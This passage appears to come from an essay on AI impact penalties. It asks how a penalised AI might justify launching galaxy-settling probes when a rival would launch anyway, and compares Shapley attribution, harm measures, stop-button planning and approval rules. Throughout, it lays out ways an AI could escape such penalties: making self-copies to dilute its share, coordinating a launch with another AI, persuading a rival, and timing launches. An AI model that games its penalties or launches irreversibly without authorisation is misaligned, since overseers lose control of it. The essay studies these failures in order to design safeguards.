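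The results show that language models sometimes attack first when they can't trust a rival, and that they did so more often with a third agent in the game. They don't show what penalised AIs would do, because the incentives are different. A penalised AI gets its worst score by launching alone, so GPT-5's rule of avoiding the worst payoff would make it refrain. Messages helped prevent attacks in a game where both sides preferred peace to a mutual attack, but two penalised AIs could use them to agree on a launch. Researchers could test how penalised AIs behave by giving the agents the totals from the two-AI table instead of Chupilkin's payoffs.

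Payne's simulated crises also had no impact penalty. Three models played 21 games as the leaders of rival nuclear powers, choosing their moves at the same time. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance, and conflict sped up when both sides found each other credible. Two penalised AIs might react similarly to a credible announcement of a launch, since it would raise the forecast chance of a launch and so lower the penalty for launching. Payne also replaced a few moves at random with more aggressive ones, and only the side whose move was replaced knew it was an accident. Even an accidental launch by one penalised AI would remove the other's penalty for launching, unless someone could still recall the probe.

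## Penalties that do not excuse a launch because a rival would make it

Designers who don't want a rival's plans to excuse the AI's launch can test any new penalty on two simple cases, each with an AI and one rival that is certain to act.

- In the backup case, either actor can fill all 100 systems alone.
- In the joint case, the AI has a launcher and the rival has the probes, so the systems fill up only if both contribute.

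Under the ordinary inaction baseline, the AI's penalty in the backup case is 0, because the rival would fill the systems anyway. In the joint case it is 1, because the rival's probes can't leave without the launcher. If the rival has the same penalty, the two actors' penalties for filling the galaxy add up to 0 in the backup case and 2 in the joint case.

Counting who holds each star system would also remove the discount for a launch that a rival would otherwise make. But designers can keep the simpler count of occupied systems and change how much of the outcome they attribute to each actor.

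### Leaving the rival out of the comparison

Designers could calculate the AI's penalty as if the rival didn't exist. In the backup case, the AI's launch takes the galaxy from empty to full, so the penalty is 1. In the joint case, the penalty is 0, because the AI's launcher can't fill the galaxy without the rival's probes. An AI with this penalty would refuse to duplicate a rival's launch, but it would supply half of a joint launch for any positive reward.

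Armstrong and Levinstein rely on that penalty of 0 in the asteroid example, where Alice and Bob each supply one coordinate for the laser. Alice can correctly believe that Bob is almost certainly on, but it ranks its actions by their effects in the unlikely worlds where a fault has kept Bob off. Trying to escape would change a great deal in those worlds, so the penalty still discourages it.

The method stops working once Alice can see that Bob is on. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that Alice would then invent complicated explanations for what it saw, and its behaviour would probably become undefined. Rivals in a launch race would be hard to overlook, since a satellite can photograph a rocket on its pad.

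A different design might avoid the problem. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) describes agents that learn a model of the world from observations but plan in a version of it that their designers have deliberately altered. The agent finds the best action in the altered world and performs it in the real one. In one example, the stop button has no effect in the altered world, so the agent has no direct reason to prevent people from pressing it. The button still works in the real world.

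Designers could remove the rival from the planning world in the same way. The AI could still recognize that there is a rocket on the pad, because Holtman uses the altered model to specify how the agent chooses, not to describe what exists. An AI that used this model for all its planning might steer a test flight into the rival's spacecraft, so using it only to calculate the penalty would be safer.

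A world without the rival is harder to define when the rival is run by people. Each AI in the laser example has a switch-on signal that could fail, which gives "Bob is off" a precise meaning. A company has no such signal, and if it had never existed, its engineers might have worked for a competitor and launched a probe there.

The designers also have to leave the rival out of both forecasts. If they remove it only from the baseline, the AI gains by stopping the rival, as it does with a starting-state baseline. If they remove it from both, the AI no longer gains by sabotage, but sabotage costs nothing either, because neither forecast contains a rival to sabotage. They could fix this by also calculating the ordinary inaction penalty and using whichever of the two is larger. At p = 0.8, the penalties are:

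| Choice | Rival left out of the baseline only | Rival left out of both forecasts | Larger of that and the inaction penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Launch | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Stop the rival | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |

The combined penalty in the last column is 1 in both the backup case and the joint case. It also removes the incentive to launch after the AI has dissuaded the rival. At that point, the penalty for refraining is still 0.8, but the penalty for launching is 1 instead of 0.2. The AI could still reduce its penalty to 0 by persuading the rival to launch after all.

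Even the combined penalty is 0 for some group launches. Suppose an AI and two other actors all launch probes, and any two of the three could fill the galaxy together but none could alone. The other two would have filled it without the AI, so the AI's inaction penalty is 0. The AI could not have filled it alone, so its penalty with the others absent is also 0. The same is true of the other two actors, so the galaxy is filled and no one is penalized.

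### Dividing the change with the Shapley value

The Shapley value, named after the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, divides a joint result among the actors who produced it. It imagines that the actors join one at a time and records how much each adds on joining. An actor's share is the average of what it adds over all possible orders. With an AI and one rival there are only two orders:

| Order of joining | AI adds in the backup case | AI adds in the joint case |
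|---|---|---|
| AI, then rival | 1 | 0 |
| Rival, then AI | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The Shapley value averages the AI's penalty over the two orders in which the AI and the rival can join. If the AI joins first, its penalty is calculated as if the rival were absent, and if it joins second, the penalty is calculated with the ordinary inaction baseline. The average penalty of 1/2 outweighs the AI's reward of 0.3 in both cases.

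For n actors, the share of actor i is

φᵢ = sum over S of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

S ranges over every group that doesn't include i, |S| is its size, and v(S) is the share of systems that fill up if only the members of S act. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly those members join before i. In the three-actor launch, the AI changes whether the systems fill up only when it joins second, which happens in a third of the orders, so its penalty is 1/3, just above the reward.

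The shares always add up to the total change, so a group can't fill the galaxy without incurring a penalty. Two penalised AIs that expect each other to launch would each score 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 by launching and 0 by staying idle, so it would no longer be stable for both to launch.

When the rival launches with probability p, the AI's expected penalty is p/2 + (1 − p) = 1 − p/2. At p = 0.8, the penalty is 0.6, compared with 0.2 under the inaction baseline. With a single rival, the penalty never falls below one half.

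This penalty can still excuse a launch when there are many rivals. If n actors are all certain to launch and each can fill the galaxy alone, each has a penalty of 1/n. With four actors, the penalty is 0.25, which is too low to stop the AI from launching. Designers would need a β above 0.3n to prevent the launch. In the earlier example of ten independent rivals, each with a 20% chance of launching, the AI's expected penalty is about 0.42. That is enough to stop it, whereas the inaction penalty of 0.11 was not.

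To calculate these shares, designers need a list of actors and a value for every combination of them. Ten actors form 1,024 combinations, counting the empty one, and 30 form more than a billion. Most of these combinations will never occur, so designers can only estimate what would happen in them.

Who belongs on the list is open to dispute. Suppose the AI launches first and the rival then gives up. If the designers list only actors who actually launched, the AI bears the whole penalty of 1. If they also list actors who would have launched, the AI bears half, and it has a reason to find as many would-be launchers as possible to reduce its share further.

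The penalty also depends on whom the designers count as a separate actor. If they count the rival's three departments separately, and the rival can launch only if all three cooperate, the AI's penalty in the backup case rises from 1/2 to 3/4. The AI could lower its penalty by making two copies of itself that can each launch alone. The original, the two copies and the rival would then be four actors, and each copy's penalty would be only 1/4, so a copy would launch for a reward of 0.3. Designers could count all the copies as one actor, but they would then have to define a copy, which is as hard as defining a subagent.

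### Preemption in theories of causation and harm

Philosophers studied the "it would have happened anyway" problem long before anyone designed an impact penalty. Under the but-for test, an event caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. This test fails in cases of preemption, where one cause produces an outcome that another would otherwise have produced. According to *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022), David Lewis used such cases to argue that an event can cause an outcome that would have occurred without it, and this conclusion is now universally accepted.

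One example involves a military drone and two neighbouring camps. One camp holds refugees, and the other holds rebels who are about to kill all the refugees. The drone can't tell the camps apart and bombs the refugees by mistake. The refugees would have died either way, but it seems clear that the drone harmed them. An inaction baseline that counted deaths would give the drone a penalty of 0.

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of causation that handles preemption. It keeps the but-for test but allows some facts to stay as they actually were. Applied to a launch in the backup case, it works like this:

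1. The AI launches first, and its probes fill all 100 systems.
2. The rival's probes fill none, because the AI's probes got there first.
3. Imagine that the AI had not launched, but keep the fact that the rival's probes filled no systems.
4. All the systems are now empty, so the AI's launch caused them to fill up.

The answer is the same for every p because the test doesn't depend on the rival's plans. The answer changes if both sets of probes arrive at the same moment and each fills the systems. Removing either launch would then still leave the galaxy full, so neither launch is a cause by itself. The two launches are a cause only together, and each one counts as part of a cause under the definition. If designers penalised only complete causes, two AIs could escape the penalty by timing their launches so that their probes arrive together.

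Beckers and colleagues build a definition of harm on this account. An event harms someone if it causes an outcome that is worse for them than the alternative and worse than a default level. They use the default to separate harm from merely failing to help. Not tipping a waiter harms him in the United States, where he can expect a tip, but not in European countries where he can't.

Suppose an empty galaxy is worth 1, a settled one is worth 0, and the default is the empty galaxy. A first launch then counts as a harm whatever the rival was going to do. The definition only classifies a launch as harmful or not. If designers turned it into a penalty equal to the loss of value, the first launcher's penalty would be 1.

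The designers have to choose the default without using the forecast of a rival launch. If an unsettled galaxy has value 1, a settled one has value 0, and a rival launches with probability p, the expected value without the AI is 1 − p. With that as the default, the AI's launch still counts as a harm at p = 0.8, because the settled galaxy's value of 0 is below the default of 0.2. At p = 1 the default is also 0, so the launch no longer counts as a harm.

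Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, measure harm by amount. They compare what happened with what would have happened under a default action and count only the losses:

harm = expected value of max(0, U(default action) − U(actual action))

Here U is how good the outcome is for the person affected. In one of their examples, a disease kills half of untreated patients, and a treatment cures 80% of patients and kills the other 20%. The treatment's expected harm is 0.1 rather than 0.2, because half of those it kills would have died of the disease. The same discount applies to the harm of launching. If the default action is to refrain, the harm of a launch is 0.2 at p = 0.8 and 0 in the backup case.

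Richens and colleagues notice the problem and offer a second measure, direct harm. In their example, Alice steals Bob's golf clubs moments before Eve would have stolen them. The total harm is 0, because Bob would have lost the clubs anyway. To find the direct harm, they imagine that Alice had not stolen the clubs but keep Eve's actual behaviour fixed. Eve didn't steal anything, so Bob still has his clubs there, and Alice's direct harm is 1. An AI that launched first would also have a direct harm of 1, whatever the value of p.

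If the AI launches first in the backup case, the methods give these penalties:

| Method | Backup case | Joint case |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary inaction baseline | 0 | 1 |
| Rival assumed absent | 1 | 0 |
| Larger of those two | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Beckers and colleagues, with an empty galaxy as the default | 1 | 1 |
| Richens and colleagues, total harm | 0 | 1 |
| Richens and colleagues, direct harm | 1 | 1 |

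Unlike the count of occupied systems, the harm measures require someone to decide that a settled galaxy is worse than an empty one, and for whom. They also require a causal model of which events block which others. Beckers and colleagues admit that deciding whether harm occurred is intractable in general, but they expect practical cases to need only a few variables. Richens and colleagues think that this kind of definition is too hard to compute for many machine learning models.

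### A designed safe policy as the baseline

Designers could replace inaction as the baseline with the expert-designed safe policy that Lindner and colleagues suggest, without changing how they treat the rival. If that policy leaves the rival alone, the discount for the rival's expected launch remains, as it does with the fixed default at the launch site.

Using a safe policy that restrains the rival as the baseline would raise the penalty for launching. Suppose the policy is to watch the rival's launch sites and report any preparations to inspectors, which lowers the forecast probability of a rival launch from 0.8 to 0.1. The penalty for launching is then 0.9, but the penalty for sitting idle is 0.7, so the AI has to keep monitoring the rival to avoid a penalty.

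That might be what the designers want, but the experts would have to get the policy right. Lindner and colleagues say that designing safe baselines for tasks that need continuous control is an open problem. Monitoring a rival that keeps changing its plans is probably such a task.

A default policy can also hide harm that the policy does. Beckers and colleagues raise this objection to Richens and colleagues' use of default actions. For example, a doctor follows the clinical guidelines, and the patient has a rare allergic reaction far worse than the original illness. If following the guidelines is the default action, the doctor did no harm by definition. Richens and colleagues would choose "no treatment" as the default when the question is whether the treatment was harmful.

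If the experts' safe policy included launching as soon as the forecast probability of a rival launch passed 95%, an AI that followed it would receive a penalty of 0. The safe policy therefore shouldn't include a launch, even one the experts consider justified.

### Requiring authorisation

A flat rule against launching without authorisation doesn't compare forecasts, so an AI that follows it refrains at p = 0.99 just as it does at p = 0. The designers have to name the forbidden act, which gives up some of the generality that made impact penalties attractive. That loss seems small when the rule covers a single act that nobody may be able to reverse.

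A rule against launching might not stop the AI from handing its launcher to the rival. Forbidding any contribution to a launch would stop that, but it might also rule out ordinary research on rocket engines. The rule therefore has to specify which contributions it forbids, for instance supplying equipment that is useful mainly for sending self-replicating probes.

Nayebi proposes a ranked set of objectives for an AI. Waiting for human approval comes first, so the AI would always ask a person before launching a probe. The objectives below it are, in order, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, having low impact and doing the task. The AI scores +1 on the top objective if it proposes an action and waits for a reply, and −1 if it acts without approval or switches itself off.

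The low-impact objective is less reliable for this purpose. It compares the AI's beliefs about a set of chosen measures before and after an action. If the measure is whether the star systems are untouched now, a launch changes nothing at first. If the measure is the chance that they will stay untouched, a launch lowers it only from 0.2 to 0, so the penalty is again smaller because a rival would probably launch anyway.

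Nayebi also enforces the ranking with finite weights. A penalty of size c is certain to outweigh a task reward between −B and B only if its weight is more than 2B/c times the task's. With B = 0.3, the weight must be more than 3 times the task's for a penalty of 0.2, but more than 60 times for the penalty of 0.01 that a launch would incur at p = 0.99. The approval rule avoids this weakness because acting without approval scores −1 whatever the rival is going to do.

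An overseer who thinks the rival will launch anyway might approve the AI's launch for that reason, so the discount can return even when the AI needs approval. Nayebi proves that an AI can be corrigible and still leave people worse off. His guarantee that people benefit depends on an overseer who switches the AI off whenever that has the higher expected value. His model also has only one overseer, so it doesn't cover who should decide about a launch that affects everyone.

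One approval would also cover every later copy of the probe. Nayebi requires agents to pass their objectives to any agents they create, but an attacker might alter a descendant. He proves that no program can decide, for every possible altered agent, whether it will ever break the rules. Checking a limited number of steps is feasible, but probes could keep copying themselves for millions of years.

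Designers who keep an impact penalty alongside the rule must ensure that the AI can carry out a launch once people have approved it. If the penalty assumes that the rival is absent, an approved launch still incurs a penalty of 1, and an AI with a reward of 0.3 would refuse. Armstrong and Levinstein describe a technique that could help. In their example, an AI should give good stock market advice without having other large effects, so they compare only worlds in which its owners later announce that the advice made them rich. That announcement must also be possible without the AI, for example because a random stock tip turned out well.

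For a launch, the designers could compare worlds with and without the AI, using only those in which a space agency announces that an approved launch has succeeded. A human crew could have made that launch without the AI, so the galaxy is settled in both sets of worlds and its settlement adds nothing to the penalty. Anything else the AI changed along the way would still count.

### The least careful actor

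All these rules have a serious drawback if rivals don't follow them, because an AI that ignores its rivals' plans may leave the galaxy to the least careful rival.

A rule that forbids launching can lose a lot of expected value. Suppose an empty galaxy is worth 1, a galaxy settled by a careful AI is worth 0.6 because the AI leaves many systems alone, and a galaxy settled by a reckless rival is worth 0. At p = 0.8, waiting has an expected value of 0.2 and launching has a value of 0.6, so the rule loses 0.4. With these values, launching is better whenever p is above 0.4.

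Theories of harm can take the reason for an action into account. Richens and colleagues compare two stories with the same causal structure. In one, Alice steals a dollar from Bob before Eve can steal two. In the other, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who can't rescue him, shoots him to spare him the pain. They think direct harm is the right measure for the theft and total harm for the shooting, because Alice fired to prevent what Eve would have done. An AI that launches for its own reward resembles the thief, while one that launches only to keep out something worse is arguably more like the shooter.

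Beckers and colleagues separate harm from strict harm, which also requires that the alternative would not have turned out worse. They describe an autonomous car that hits a safety fence to avoid a stationary car. It injures its driver, but he would have suffered worse injuries if the car had done nothing. The car harmed him without strictly harming him, and its manufacturer could argue that this was justified. The careful AI's launch likewise harms without strictly harming, because the galaxy would have turned out worse under the rival.

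Bob disagrees. He says the car could have alerted him and that he would then have steered to safety. If he is right, the car strictly harmed him, because it had a better option. An AI that launches to keep out a reckless rival also has other options, such as alerting governments. If a warning would have stopped the rival, launching was a strict harm.

The argument for launching also depends on who counts as careful. Ten rival actors might each value their own settlement at 0.6 and everyone else's at 0. Each would conclude that it should go first, even though their valuations can't all be correct. An AI whose designers want to win the race is a poor judge of whether its settlement would be better than a rival's.

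The people in charge could take rivals into account without leaving the AI to judge whether a rival justifies a launch. They could approve a launch in advance, on the condition that a rival has already launched. The AI could then respond to a reckless rival, but it still could not launch just because it predicted that a rival would. This works only if the AI's probes can leave later and still compete, for example because they are faster.

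A conditional approval also needs a reliable way to detect rivals' launches. If the detection system has a 1% chance of a false alarm each year, the chance of at least one in a century is about 63%, and a single false alarm could trigger a launch that nobody can recall. Designers could require several independent confirmations, but in a close race the AI might launch too late while waiting for them.
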